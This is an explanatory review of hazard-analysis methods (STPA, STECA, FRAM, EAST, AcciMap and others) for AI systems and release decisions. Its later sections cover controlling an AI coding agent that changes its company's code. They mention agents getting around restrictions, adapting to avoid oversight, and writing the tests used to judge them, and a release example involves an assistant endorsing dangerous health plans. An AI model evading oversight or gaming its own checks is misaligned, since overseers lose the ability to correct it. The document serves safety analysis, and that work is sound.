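Fifteen minutes is enough to form a first impression of a method but not to judge how well it works, and Rismani and colleagues present the answers as first impressions. The practitioners' accounts of their own jobs are stronger evidence, because they had done those jobs for at least a year. These accounts suggest that teaching analysts the method would solve only part of the problem, because a release manager who loses a bonus for every delay, for example, has a reason to ignore a good analysis.

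### Testing the methods on image generators

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, went on to apply FMEA and STPA to models that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed such models. The artists and developers supplied the losses, which included loss of creativity, diversity and reputation as well as loss of quality. The researchers then used each method at three stages:

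| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't show which method is better, because the lists were not meant to be complete and the analysts chose how far to take each one. With each method, the analysts found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the model might not understand artists from those groups. But only STPA led them to consider the people who write the filter's requirements. In one of its unsafe control actions, the responsible-AI team sends the requirements too late for the product team to use them.

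The analysts did all this without details of any particular model, which is encouraging for a company that builds on somebody else's model, or whose own model nobody fully understands.

Rismani and colleagues recommend that people who know a process well, such as the team that prepares the data, carry out the FMEA. STPA needs someone with a view of the whole system. They also recommend starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because it is harder to reorganise how teams work together than to replace a component. Both analyses need updating after a significant change, new research findings, an unexpected failure or a near miss.

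One person led all six analyses, and none of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published research and reported that some appeared to be new. But a problem that nobody has written about may be important or too unlikely to matter, and the researchers had no way to tell which.

### PHASE

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used the image-generator work and two medical cases to develop Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a version of STPA for AI. *From Silos to Systems* first appeared in 2024, and its authors have since revised it. The three cases differ in how much a person controls the result:

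| Case | Type of AI | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings for premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A doctor, who makes the final decision |
| Insulin doses for people with diabetes, in Canada | Reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error | The pump, without a person |
| Storyboards for films | Text-to-image generator | An artist, who uses it as a tool |

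Rismani prepared for the insulin case by meeting two researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis case, she had one preliminary meeting with the developer and relied mainly on a published paper. She then drew three control diagrams for each case, covering different parts of development and use, and her co-authors reviewed the results.

STPA's four steps worked for all three cases, with some changes. PHASE analysts consider losses such as privacy, justice and creativity alongside injury. They draw the system's boundary around the work of developing and using a model, since developers choose the data but don't directly control what the model learns from it. They also allow a component to change roles. The sepsis algorithm advises doctors who may ignore its warnings, but it in effect controls them if their hospital requires them to follow the warnings. The software is the same either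 way, so an analyst has to read the hospital's policy to know which role the algorithm has.

The fourth change concerns loss scenarios in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. Retraining, an update or a new group of users can all cause this. Leveson had already observed that most accidents follow a change that undermines an assumption behind the design, so *From Silos to Systems* goes too far in calling such scenarios unique to AI. AI is unusual in how often such changes happen and how little of them may be visible from outside.

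The PHASE guideline recommends updating the analysis especially when the control diagram changes. This advice needs to be extended to changes in the model itself, which also require a new analysis. In the release example, the company could retrain the assistant on another month of ratings and release a much more flattering version without changing the diagram.

The researchers tried early versions of the guideline with graduate students and in workshops, and used the feedback to improve it. They have not shown that PHASE prevented any harm, or that it reveals more than ordinary STPA does when used by someone who knows AI. They also point out that a careless analyst can leave out the social factors that the method allows for. To guard against this, they suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists.

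Most of the work from 2025 is proposals and demonstrations. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to check the ethics of AI systems, and counts loss of fairness as a loss, just as it does loss of property. Barrett and colleagues added their prompts for loss of control at the end of that year. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that companies without a structured method start with a small trial. One or two people would analyse a single threat, add controls, and repeat the analysis to see whether the controls help. Such trials would provide some of the evidence that the practitioners asked for in 2022.

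### The case for starting before AGI exists

Paul Salmon and his colleagues want this kind of analysis throughout the life of artificial general intelligence, starting before anyone builds it. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasons. Developers may get only one chance to manage such a system properly, and if it can redesign itself, the first set of controls may soon stop working.

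They also reviewed research on these risks and found little to build on. They searched three databases and the reference lists of relevant papers, and only 16 peer-reviewed articles met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions. Only three described what the AGI would be used for, which an analyst needs to know to diagram its tasks, controllers or users.

*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of ten specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, who also wrote the paper. Each independently wrote answers to three questions about the main risks of AGI, the human factors concepts that matter, and how the discipline could help. Salmon then summarised the answers.

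Most of them agreed that human factors methods should play a part in AGI development, and several wanted closer work with AI developers. Five named cognitive work analysis as a suitable method, three named EAST and three named Net-HARMS. This is not an independent endorsement, since Salmon helped invent Net-HARMS and Neville Stanton helped develop EAST.

The paper's abstract also reports broad agreement that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but the individual answers are more divided. The summary table lists existential threats for six of the ten. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University did not think AGI was possible, and argued that developers should build systems that do one thing reliably. Missy Cummings of George Mason University was more concerned about people trusting existing AI too much, and expected somebody to die after taking medical advice from ChatGPT. Catherine Burns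 of the University of Waterloo thought the danger lay in people, who might use AGI badly or teach it their prejudices.

They also disagreed about whether their discipline could make a difference. Salmon was optimistic, provided that human factors specialists joined the teams building AI instead of talking to each other. Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida expected companies to ignore these specialists whenever profits were at stake, and thought professional standards would take too long to affect such a fast-moving technology. Scott McLean, who led the MILTON study, saw problems in the methods. Most give a static picture and take a long time to apply, and he doubted that a hierarchical method like STAMP would suit future systems organised as networks.

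Tony Carden of WorkSafe Victoria, an Australian regulator, made the most practical argument. He expected AI to become general gradually, gaining one ability after another, so analysts could examine how each new ability interacts with people, institutions and the system's existing abilities. This is good advice even if Cooke is right and AGI never arrives, because it would also apply to a chat assistant that gains access to a pharmacy.

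### From a finding to a decision

An analyst's finding has no effect until it changes what somebody does. In the release example, STPA showed that the manager might approve a candidate that endorses dangerous plans, because no test includes a user who has one. The company can use this finding in four ways:

| Use | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Evaluation requirement | The evaluation team runs 3,000 test conversations in which users describe dangerous plans, including some who object to a warning |
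| Release condition | The manager may not approve a candidate that endorses a plan in any of these conversations, or whose results are incomplete |
| Monitoring signal | Doctors read 1,500 randomly chosen health conversations each week, and a single endorsement starts an investigation |
| Named responsibility | The head of evaluation keeps the tests up to date, the release manager answers for the approval, and a named deputy can order a rollback when the manager is away |

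The number of tests needed depends on the rate of bad replies the company will accept. By the rule used in the STPA analysis, 3,000 conversations without a bad reply would give it 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

This is a demanding condition. Even a candidate that gives a bad reply only once in 10,000 such conversations has about a 26 per cent chance of failing:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

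Repeating the tests until the candidate passes defeats their purpose, but a manager with a deadline will be tempted to call the failure bad luck and run them again. A candidate with a true rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, and about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three. The company should therefore decide beforehand what happens after a failure. For example, it might require the training team to correct the candidate and the evaluation team to then test it with new conversations.

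How much the weekly review detects depends on how often the assistant goes wrong. If it endorses a dangerous plan in one of every 500 health conversations, the chance that a sample of 1,500 contains at least one of these is:

1 − (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If it does so only once in 100,000 conversations, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. The review is good at detecting a version that has become much worse, but it will probably miss rare failures. The company still needs to collect complaints and give outside doctors a way to report cases where patients followed bad advice. When anyone finds a dangerous reply, the evaluation team should add similar conversations to the test set.

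Responsibility needs to be assigned to a named person, because otherwise each team can reasonably assume that another has done the work. That person also needs authority, which the practitioners interviewed in 2022 often lacked. In the release example, a deputy without the authority to order a weekend rollback would still have to telephone the absent manager, so the rollback would be no faster.

A control structure also helps people assign responsibility after something goes wrong. In the sepsis case, *From Silos to Systems* traces a misdiagnosis to three possible sources: missing data, a badly trained model or a doctor who misunderstood the warning. A different person can correct each one. More than one may have contributed, so the company shouldn't stop looking when it finds the first.

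### What companies and laws require

The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 relied mainly on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. To choose thresholds, the companies used threat models, which describe how an AI system, or someone using it, might cause harm. Threat modelling is part of a hazard analysis, but STPA analysts also examine how each decision inside the company could be wrong, which threat modelling does not normally include.

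*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* urges developers to describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks, or at least refer to it. Outsiders could then judge whether the method was likely to miss hazards. Readers may currently learn which dangers a company tests for, but not how it decided the list was complete.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a systematic analysis. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories agree to identify systemic risks, develop scenarios for them, model and estimate the risks, and decide whether they are acceptable. They also agree to assign responsibility for managing the risks at each level of the organisation. The code does not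 prescribe STPA or any other method of finding hazards, so a signatory could use STPA to produce its scenarios or rely on a meeting of experts.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is less specific about analysis. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews its safeguards before a release, and what would lead it to update the framework. A company can meet these requirements by using capability thresholds, without analyzing how its own teams interact.

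SB 53 would also not cover the hazard in the release example. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An assistant that persuades people to stop taking their medicine harms them one at a time, so even if the total passed 50, it would be difficult to call this a single incident. A company that analyses only what the law requires could therefore leave out one of the more likely ways its product could hurt people.

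### Keeping up with frequent releases

The most common practical objection is that AI companies change their products too fast for methods like these. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and a company can alter a system prompt in an afternoon, so a two-month analysis would describe a product that no longer exists. Hancock and McLean both raise versions of this objection, and the practitioners in 2022 also worried about time.

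Defenders of the methods reply that analysts don't have to start again each time. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, they can often reuse parts of the first analysis, so later ones take less work. This is plausible for the release example. If the training team adds a month of new ratings, the loss, the hazard, the control structure and the ten unsafe control actions stay the same. The analysts need to revisit only the scenarios that depend on the ratings, which might take a day.

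A statement from the analysis, such as "the manager might approve a candidate that endorses dangerous plans", remains true from one version to the next, but test results do not carry over. If a candidate endorsed no dangerous plans in 3,000 conversations, that result applies only to that candidate, because training can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data. The evaluation team therefore has to repeat all the safety tests for each new version. Software can run most of these conversations quickly, while people do the slower work of deciding what to test.

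More fundamentally, redoing only the changed parts assumes that the rest of the system is unaffected, which is the assumption systemic methods were designed to avoid. The GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. A team that checks five changes one at a time has not examined how any of the ten possible pairs interact.

Analysts can reduce this danger by following the links outwards from each change, as in Net-HARMS, and by testing the combined candidate as well as the individual changes. They can also set a limit, such as five changes or six months, after which they review the whole analysis even if every change seemed minor. Small changes could then go ahead quickly, while a new tool or a new group of users would have to wait for a fuller analysis. This would sometimes delay the release, but the leadership sets the deadlines in the release example and can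 move them.

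## Choosing and combining methods

A company that updates its assistant every few weeks can't apply every method to every version, so it has to choose. The release example helps with this choice because all four analyses start from the same actors, tasks and hazard.

| Method | Main findings | Found only in this analysis | Missed | Input needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA with broken nodes | The rating log has no place for harm, so approval guides both training and monitoring | Training and monitoring share one incomplete source | Who decides, and when; a rollback that comes too late | The system's purposes and resources, from documents and people who know it |
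| STPA | The manager approves a dangerous candidate, or leaves it in use, because of missing tests and misread ratings | Refusing a release can prolong harm; a rollback may not reach the phone app | How a bad approval weakens later monitoring | Who has authority over what, and what feedback they get |
| EAST with broken links | The manager doesn't learn what the tests covered; complaints don't reach the training team | A doctor may know of an injury but has no link to the company | Ratings that arrive on time but measure the wrong thing | A list of who tells whom what, from records or interviews |
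| Net-HARMS | Weak tests lead to a bad approval and then to careless monitoring | Monitoring is likely to be weakest when evaluation has failed | The leadership's choice of deadline | A full list of tasks, and people who do them |

All four analyses led to the missing test for dangerous plans, but this is not evidence that the methods can foresee hazards. The release example imitates incidents such as the GPT-4o update, and its description states what the tests cover, so anyone who read it with the hazard in mind could have noticed the gap without using a method. Testing foresight would mean giving analysts a system whose faults nobody knows yet, then waiting to see what goes wrong.

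The differences between the analyses are more useful, though some of them only reflect where each analysis stopped. An EAST analyst who also asks about false messages will notice that the ratings mislead the company. A Net-HARMS analyst who adds a task called "set goals and deadlines" will include the leadership in the analysis. Other omissions come from the form of the diagram. An abstraction hierarchy doesn't represent time, so even a carefully drawn one won't show that a rollback came too late.

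The analyses also suggest different changes. The CWA finding is a reason to change what the log records, and the STPA finding is a reason to change the manager's rule for approval. After the EAST analysis, the evaluation team would list untested hazards at the top of its report. After Net-HARMS, the company would have doctors review conversations regardless of the test results. Any one of these changes would make users safer, so a company with time for only one method would still benefit.

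### Eight analyses of one collision

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton (2019) applied eight methods to the fatal 2018 Uber collision in Arizona, in which the test car hit a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. The RAC Foundation, a British transport research organisation, commissioned the work to choose a method for a trial of road collision investigations. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) then published the comparison as a journal article under the same main title.

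| Method | How it represents an accident | What the analysis showed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Events joined by AND and OR gates | The pedestrian crossed in the wrong place, the emergency braking did not work, and the driver reacted too late |
| Bow-tie | Threats on one side of a dangerous event, consequences on the other | None of the defences against the threats worked |
| STEP | A timeline with a row for each actor | The driver looked up about half a second before the impact |
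| HFACS | A fixed list of human and organisational failings | Uber gave one driver too many tasks and did not identify risky behaviour in its test programme |
| FRAM | Linked activities that vary in how well they go | Seven of 13 activities did not go as safe operation required |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, actors and information | 22 of 61 nodes performed poorly |
| CAST | A control structure | Controls were inadequate at every level, from international standards to the car |
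| AcciMap | Causes arranged by level | Commercial competition, missing standards and a dispute over permits all influenced the test programme |

(The EAST analysis used "broken nodes", but these were nodes in its three networks, not items in an abstraction hierarchy.)

All eight analyses include the decision by Uber's engineers to disable the car's emergency braking because false alarms made the ride erratic. They differ mainly in how much they cover beyond what happened on the street. The STEP timeline starts when the driver takes the car out of the garage at about 21:14. The fault tree goes back further, to the eight-hour shifts that one person spent alone in an automated car.

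The AcciMap also shows why the car was in Arizona. Uber had planned to test in California but refused to apply for permits there, and the state revoked its cars' registrations. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. The CAST diagram leaves out this history but, unlike the AcciMap, shows that Volvo, which built the car, had let Uber disable the braking system.

These differences affect what an investigator would recommend. Stanton and colleagues derived 21 possible recommendations at eight levels from the AcciMap. For example, Uber could put two drivers in each car and leave the braking system on. The city could fence off a paved strip in the middle of the road that looked like a pedestrian crossing. Governments could require permits for tests on public roads. An investigator who had only the timeline would have the material to recommend the changes at Uber but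 not the permits.

Three human factors specialists, Stanton, Salmon and Guy Walker, then rated the methods. Here are some of their practical ratings for the systemic ones:

| | AcciMap | CAST | EAST | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to apply | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Reliance on people who know the system | Medium | High | High | Medium |

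Stanton and colleagues concluded that the most suitable method for investigating road collisions was AcciMap together with an Actor Map, which shows everyone who shares responsibility for safety. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels the researchers considered, from government down to equipment. AcciMap also reflected six of seven principles of accident causation taken from Rasmussen's work. It missed the seventh, the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice, because a map of causes doesn't show change over time. The RAC Foundation later chose AcciMap for its trial, according to the *RCIP Feasibility Study*.

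Rasmussen invented AcciMap, so a test based on his principles favours it, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge. The raters had also carried out the analyses themselves. But Stanton helped develop EAST and still preferred AcciMap, so loyalty to his own method doesn't explain the result. Another problem is that the ratings for EAST describe its broken-links version, which the researchers did not use on this collision.

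The comparison can't show which explanation was best, because the researchers had no independent account of the causes to check the explanations against. The official investigation was still under way, so they relied on its short preliminary report and on news articles. They considered consistency and accuracy the most important methodological criteria, but found little evidence that most of the methods meet them. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues later tested the consistency of AcciMap and CAST. The ratings are better treated as experienced analysts' opinions about effort and coverage, and they don't include CWA or Net-HARMS.

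### Reading a developer's plans with STECA

The Uber study compared explanations of a past event. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined three methods to analyse a possible future one. They studied a generic company that develops advanced AI and lets an AI agent write and change its own internal code. The danger was that people might become unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

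One of the three was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a plan. Cody Fleming introduced it in an MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). Fleming and Leveson proposed it for air traffic control in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (2015). STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control what, through which actions and with what feedback.

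AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. They used the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and laws such as SB 53. They then analysed it in two passes:

1. **What do the official sources specify?** The analyst builds a control structure using only the companies' own publications and laws in force. For each part, the analyst records whether the sources state it, imply it or leave it out. The analyst doesn't fill the gaps with guesses. This pass produces a list of requirements that the plan must meet to make sense.
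2. **Does other evidence support it?** The analyst compares each requirement with independent research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks it as supported, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" identifies something the company would have to disclose before an outsider could check it.

In the release example, a plan might state that "the company can withdraw a bad version". The plan names nobody, so in the first pass the analyst writes "absent" next to the action rather than assuming that the release manager does it. In the second pass, the analyst might find an interview in which a former employee says that every rollback had to wait for a vice-president. That would identify who decides and raise a new question about delay.

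The first pass gave Carlucci and colleagues a control structure with 21 rows and about 50 items where the public record was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but much less so about who sets policy and coordinates the work. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date;
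- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and summarising it every quarter;
- pausing or restricting the use of a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that the second of these is a legal duty. Their table shows that the fourth is too, since SB 53 requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. A company could well have someone doing each of the four jobs without announcing it, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. But outsiders can't check that a responsibility is being handled well without knowing who holds it.

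The sources also don't identify who writes the policy behind each of the four mechanisms they describe for enforcing limits on what the agent may do. Staff review the agent's changes one at a time, so if nobody is responsible for the whole policy, nobody may notice how much small exceptions have added up over a year.

The researchers also report that the sources name somebody who can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. This finding is less clear than the others, because in one row of their control table the senior safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of a model's use, which seems to include reducing it.

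### When a correct decision comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The company's code was the process they controlled. The analysis covered six losses and eight hazards. The researchers highlighted one unsafe action, in which the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful.

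They give two ways this could happen. The warning might be slow to reach the team, or the team might get it promptly and then need several approvals before acting. No part has to fail in either case. The total delay is easy to calculate:

Total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

OpenAI has reported that its review of internal coding agents takes place about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Suppose that the company then takes 20 minutes to decide and five to stop the agent:

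30 + 20 + 5 = 55 minutes

If the agent's change takes effect after 40 minutes, the order to stop comes 15 minutes too late. (Only the 30-minute figure is real; the other times are illustrative.) More accurate monitoring wouldn't help, because the monitoring was already correct. If the 30 minutes start only when a session ends, an error early in a day-long session could go unaddressed for hours.

Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that oversight work faster than the agent in anything that affects safety. If it can't, the company should slow the agent down or hold its changes until the reviewers catch up. The same reasoning applies to the release example, where requirement B3 gives the manager X hours to roll back a dangerous version. A company can't know whether it can meet any given value of X until it has measured its three delays.

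The researchers used one language model to generate about 250 scenarios, which they checked, and another to sort these into 35 general types. They warn that using the models may have influenced which scenarios they considered, so the list is best treated as a set of candidates.

### How ordinary adjustments add up

The third method, Hollnagel's FRAM, is for systems in which the controls are well designed and people mostly do what they should. The analyst describes each activity, which FRAM calls a function, by up to six aspects. Here they are for the release decision in the release example:

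| Aspect | Meaning | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what the activity changes | The candidate and its test results |
| Output | What the activity produces | An approved version |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The evaluation team has finished its tests |
| Resource | What it uses up | The manager's time and attention |
| Control | What regulates it | The rule for approving candidates |
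| Time | When it must happen, or how long it may take | The leadership's deadline |

Two activities are linked when the output of one becomes an aspect of the next, such as its input or deadline. Evaluation produces test results that are an input to the release decision, and the leadership's planning sets the deadline for that decision. An EAST task network could show both links, but its arrows would not distinguish an input from a deadline.

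The analyst then asks how each output normally varies and what happens if several vary at once. For example, the evaluation team might finish a day late, as it sometimes does, leaving the manager an hour instead of an afternoon to read the report. The manager then reads only the summary, which is short because the team was in a hurry. Each of these would ordinarily be harmless alone, but together they might let a dangerous candidate through.

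Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI developer with six functions. Four are daily activities: a developer directs the agent, the agent writes code, staff and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team reviews what the agent did. The other two supply the computing infrastructure and the policies.

The policies affect all four daily activities, which is how drift can arise. Staff grant exceptions to get work done. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The requirements for reviewing code stay the same while the agent produces more and more of it. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure for productivity and weaken control. Rasmussen described the same drift in shipping and chemical plants. The FRAM diagram also shows why several safeguards might weaken together.

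A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a company has four independent safeguards, and each misses one problem in ten. The chance that all four miss the same problem is:

0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a year of small adjustments doubles each safeguard's miss rate:

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 16 in 10,000

No safeguard's failure rate has more than doubled, but sixteen times as many problems now get past all of them. A manager who checks the safeguards separately could easily find each one acceptable. If the drift has also made the safeguards less independent, the increase is more than sixteenfold.

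Two other patterns concern timing and feedback. When a company replaces the agent's model with a more capable one, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model. As the agent writes more of the company's code, including its tests, staff increasingly judge new work against standards that the agent helped to create. The researchers considered two more patterns but dropped them, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

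### What a combination adds, and its limits

The three analyses fit together well. STECA found no one in the public record who is responsible for updating certain policies, and the FRAM analysis described what could happen if no one actually is. STPA identified delay as a danger, and the FRAM diagram showed where a monitoring result could arrive after staff had accepted the code. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the same researchers did all three analyses using largely the same sources.

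Carlucci and colleagues had access only to public documents. This limits FRAM the most, because its users are supposed to observe how people actually work, and published policies describe only how a company intends them to work. The drift pattern is therefore a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet confirmed it inside an AI company. The researchers also note that other analysts could reasonably have drawn different control structures.

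By design, the study does not rank the risks, because ranking them would require data on how often things go wrong and how serious the results are, and companies don't publish this. That is a sound reason, but a safety team with one free month could not use the study to decide how to spend it. The company would have to rank the risks itself, using its own incident records and figures on how much work its reviewers handle.

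FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions and that nobody is working against the safeguards. This is usually reasonable for nurses or pilots, but it may not hold for an AI agent, and some of the companies' own reports already describe agents getting around restrictions. If an agent adapted its behaviour to avoid oversight, a FRAM analysis could mistake this for ordinary variation. The researchers had to set aside a second assumption, that machines vary little in how they perform, because it clearly did not fit an AI agent.

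The study suggests a useful distinction between two kinds of evidence. A company can answer the questions from STECA and STPA by describing who is responsible for what. To answer those from FRAM, it needs measurements over time, such as how long it takes to act on a warning, how many exceptions are in force and how old they are, and how much code each reviewer has to check. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries of these measurements and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because publishing some details could weaken security.

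### Which method for which question

The company should choose a method based on what it needs to know, because a method that suits one question may be a waste of time on another.

| Question | Method | Best stage | Evidence needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system need in order to achieve its purposes, and what depends on what? | CWA with broken nodes | Early design, or a major redesign | Purposes and resources | Medium for the hierarchy alone, high for all five phases |
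| Is somebody responsible for every safeguard? | STECA | Planning, or a review by outsiders | Plans, policies and laws | Medium |
| How could a decision be unsafe, and why would somebody make it? | STPA | From design to release | Roles, authority and feedback | Medium for one or two decisions, high for a whole company |
| What if information doesn't arrive? | EAST with broken links | Once tasks and roles are settled | Messages, access logs or interviews | Medium |
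| How could a problem in one task spread to others? | Net-HARMS | Once the tasks are settled | A full task list, and people from each task | Medium for the first pass, high for the second |
| Could ordinary variation add up to danger? | FRAM | After release | Observation of real work over time | High |
| Which decisions and conditions led to this incident? | AcciMap | Soon after an incident | Reports and timelines | Low |
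| Why did those decisions seem right? | CAST | After an incident, once records are available | Interviews, and records from before the event | High |

The times for EAST, FRAM, AcciMap and CAST follow the ratings by Stanton and colleagues. The others are rough estimates based on the size of worked examples, since published figures are scarce. One of the few comes from Google, which tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the trial took about five months of one person's work. That is little effort compared with the harm from four major incidents, though an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

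The evidence available can rule out a method that would otherwise suit the question. An outside researcher can do a STECA from published documents but can't do a proper FRAM analysis without seeing people at work. A start-up that is still deciding who will do what has no messages to map for EAST. After an incident, before anyone has agreed to an interview, an investigator can draw an AcciMap with dotted lines and question marks and use it to decide whom to interview for the CAST.

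A company with one analyst and two weeks before a release should probably use STPA and limit it to the decisions to release and to roll back. In the release example, these two decisions produced ten unsafe control actions, whereas the two passes of Net-HARMS required 190 prompts. The analyst could then spend a day examining what would happen if the links that supply information to the release manager were broken. This plan would leave out a great deal, including most of what happens in training, and the analyst should list the omissions for whoever signs the approval.

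### A sensible order

With more time, analysts can use the results of one method as the starting point for the next:

1. Agree on the losses and hazards, and use the same list throughout. Otherwise the analysts may find different risks simply because they were worried about different things.
2. Draw an abstraction hierarchy while the design is still open. If the company has written plans, use STECA to look for safeguards that belong to nobody.
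3. Use STPA on the decisions that could do the most harm. The gaps from STECA show which controllers and feedback to ask about.
4. Break the links that those decisions depend on. Each feedback arrow in the control structure is a link to check.
5. Take the two or three most serious risks and follow them into connected tasks with Net-HARMS. This avoids the enormous lists that come from tracing every risk.
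6. After the release, observe the work and use FRAM to look for drift. If there is an incident, investigate it with AcciMap or CAST and correct the earlier analyses.

Few companies would need all six steps. If STPA has already produced more requirements than a team can carry out, the team would do better to stop there and make the changes. Even a team that completes every step may miss hazards, because no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

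Reusing results saves time but copies mistakes. If the control structure leaves out a contractor who labels the training data, an EAST network based on it will leave out the contractor too, and so will the Net-HARMS task list. McLean and colleagues took this risk when they drew MILTON's networks using an abstraction hierarchy and a control structure. To reduce the risk, somebody who hasn't seen the control structure can draw the EAST network from interviews, and the analysts can then compare the two. This takes a few more days, so it makes most sense for the decisions that could hurt the most people.

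Carlucci and colleagues propose a shorter sequence of STECA, STPA and then FRAM, because it follows a system from plan to design to daily use. The proposal is reasonable but untested, since they ran the three methods in parallel for practical reasons. They recommend that future studies find out which order works best. The six steps above are also untested. A company could try them on a small scale by having two teams analyse the same system. One team would reuse results from step to step while the other started each analysis afresh, and the company would compare what each team found and how long it took.

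## Checking whether an analysis can be trusted

A release manager who receives a hazard analysis usually has no time to repeat it, so they need another way to judge how far to rely on it. Researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability means that different analysts, or the same analyst a month later, get the same results. Validity means that the analysis is accurate, listing real risks and leaving out no important ones. Analysts can agree and still be wrong; for example, if everyone in a company assumes that good ratings mean safe replies, their lists will match but all omit the same danger.

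The people who develop and teach these methods have been slow to measure the methods' reliability and validity. *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* revisits a challenge from over 15 years earlier, that ergonomics should report both for its methods if it wants to keep its standing among engineers. A review of the methods books published since then found very little change.

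### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose experts have listed 40 risks for the release example. An analyst working alone lists 30, and 18 of them match risks on the experts' list:

Hit rate = 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45

Precision = 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60

The analyst found 45 per cent of the experts' risks (the hit rate), and 60 per cent of the analyst's entries were on the experts' list (the precision). The 22 risks that only the experts listed are misses, and the 12 that only the analyst listed are false alarms. A study should report both percentages because it is easy to raise one while lowering the other. An analyst who lists every imaginable risk will miss very little but raise many false alarms, as in the rafting study, where the hit rate was about 97 per cent and the precision about 7 per cent.

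Reliability requires a different calculation, because neither analyst counts as the correct one. If one lists 30 risks, another lists 25, and they share 12, then:

Different risks found = 30 + 25 − 12 = 43

Overlap = 12 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.28

Each of the other 31 risks was found by only one of the two analysts, so a company that hired just one would have received a very different list.

These figures all depend on someone deciding which entries match. "The manager approves a dangerous candidate" and "the release decision relies on incomplete tests" might count as one risk or two. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, where they built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. An early version reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controller different names. The researchers then matched entries by shared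 words, but this still missed many paraphrases. Matching by meaning raised match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. A reliability figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they matched entries.

Many studies combine the results into one score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR), which are possible entries that both lists leave out:

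MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Researchers in this field treat about 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

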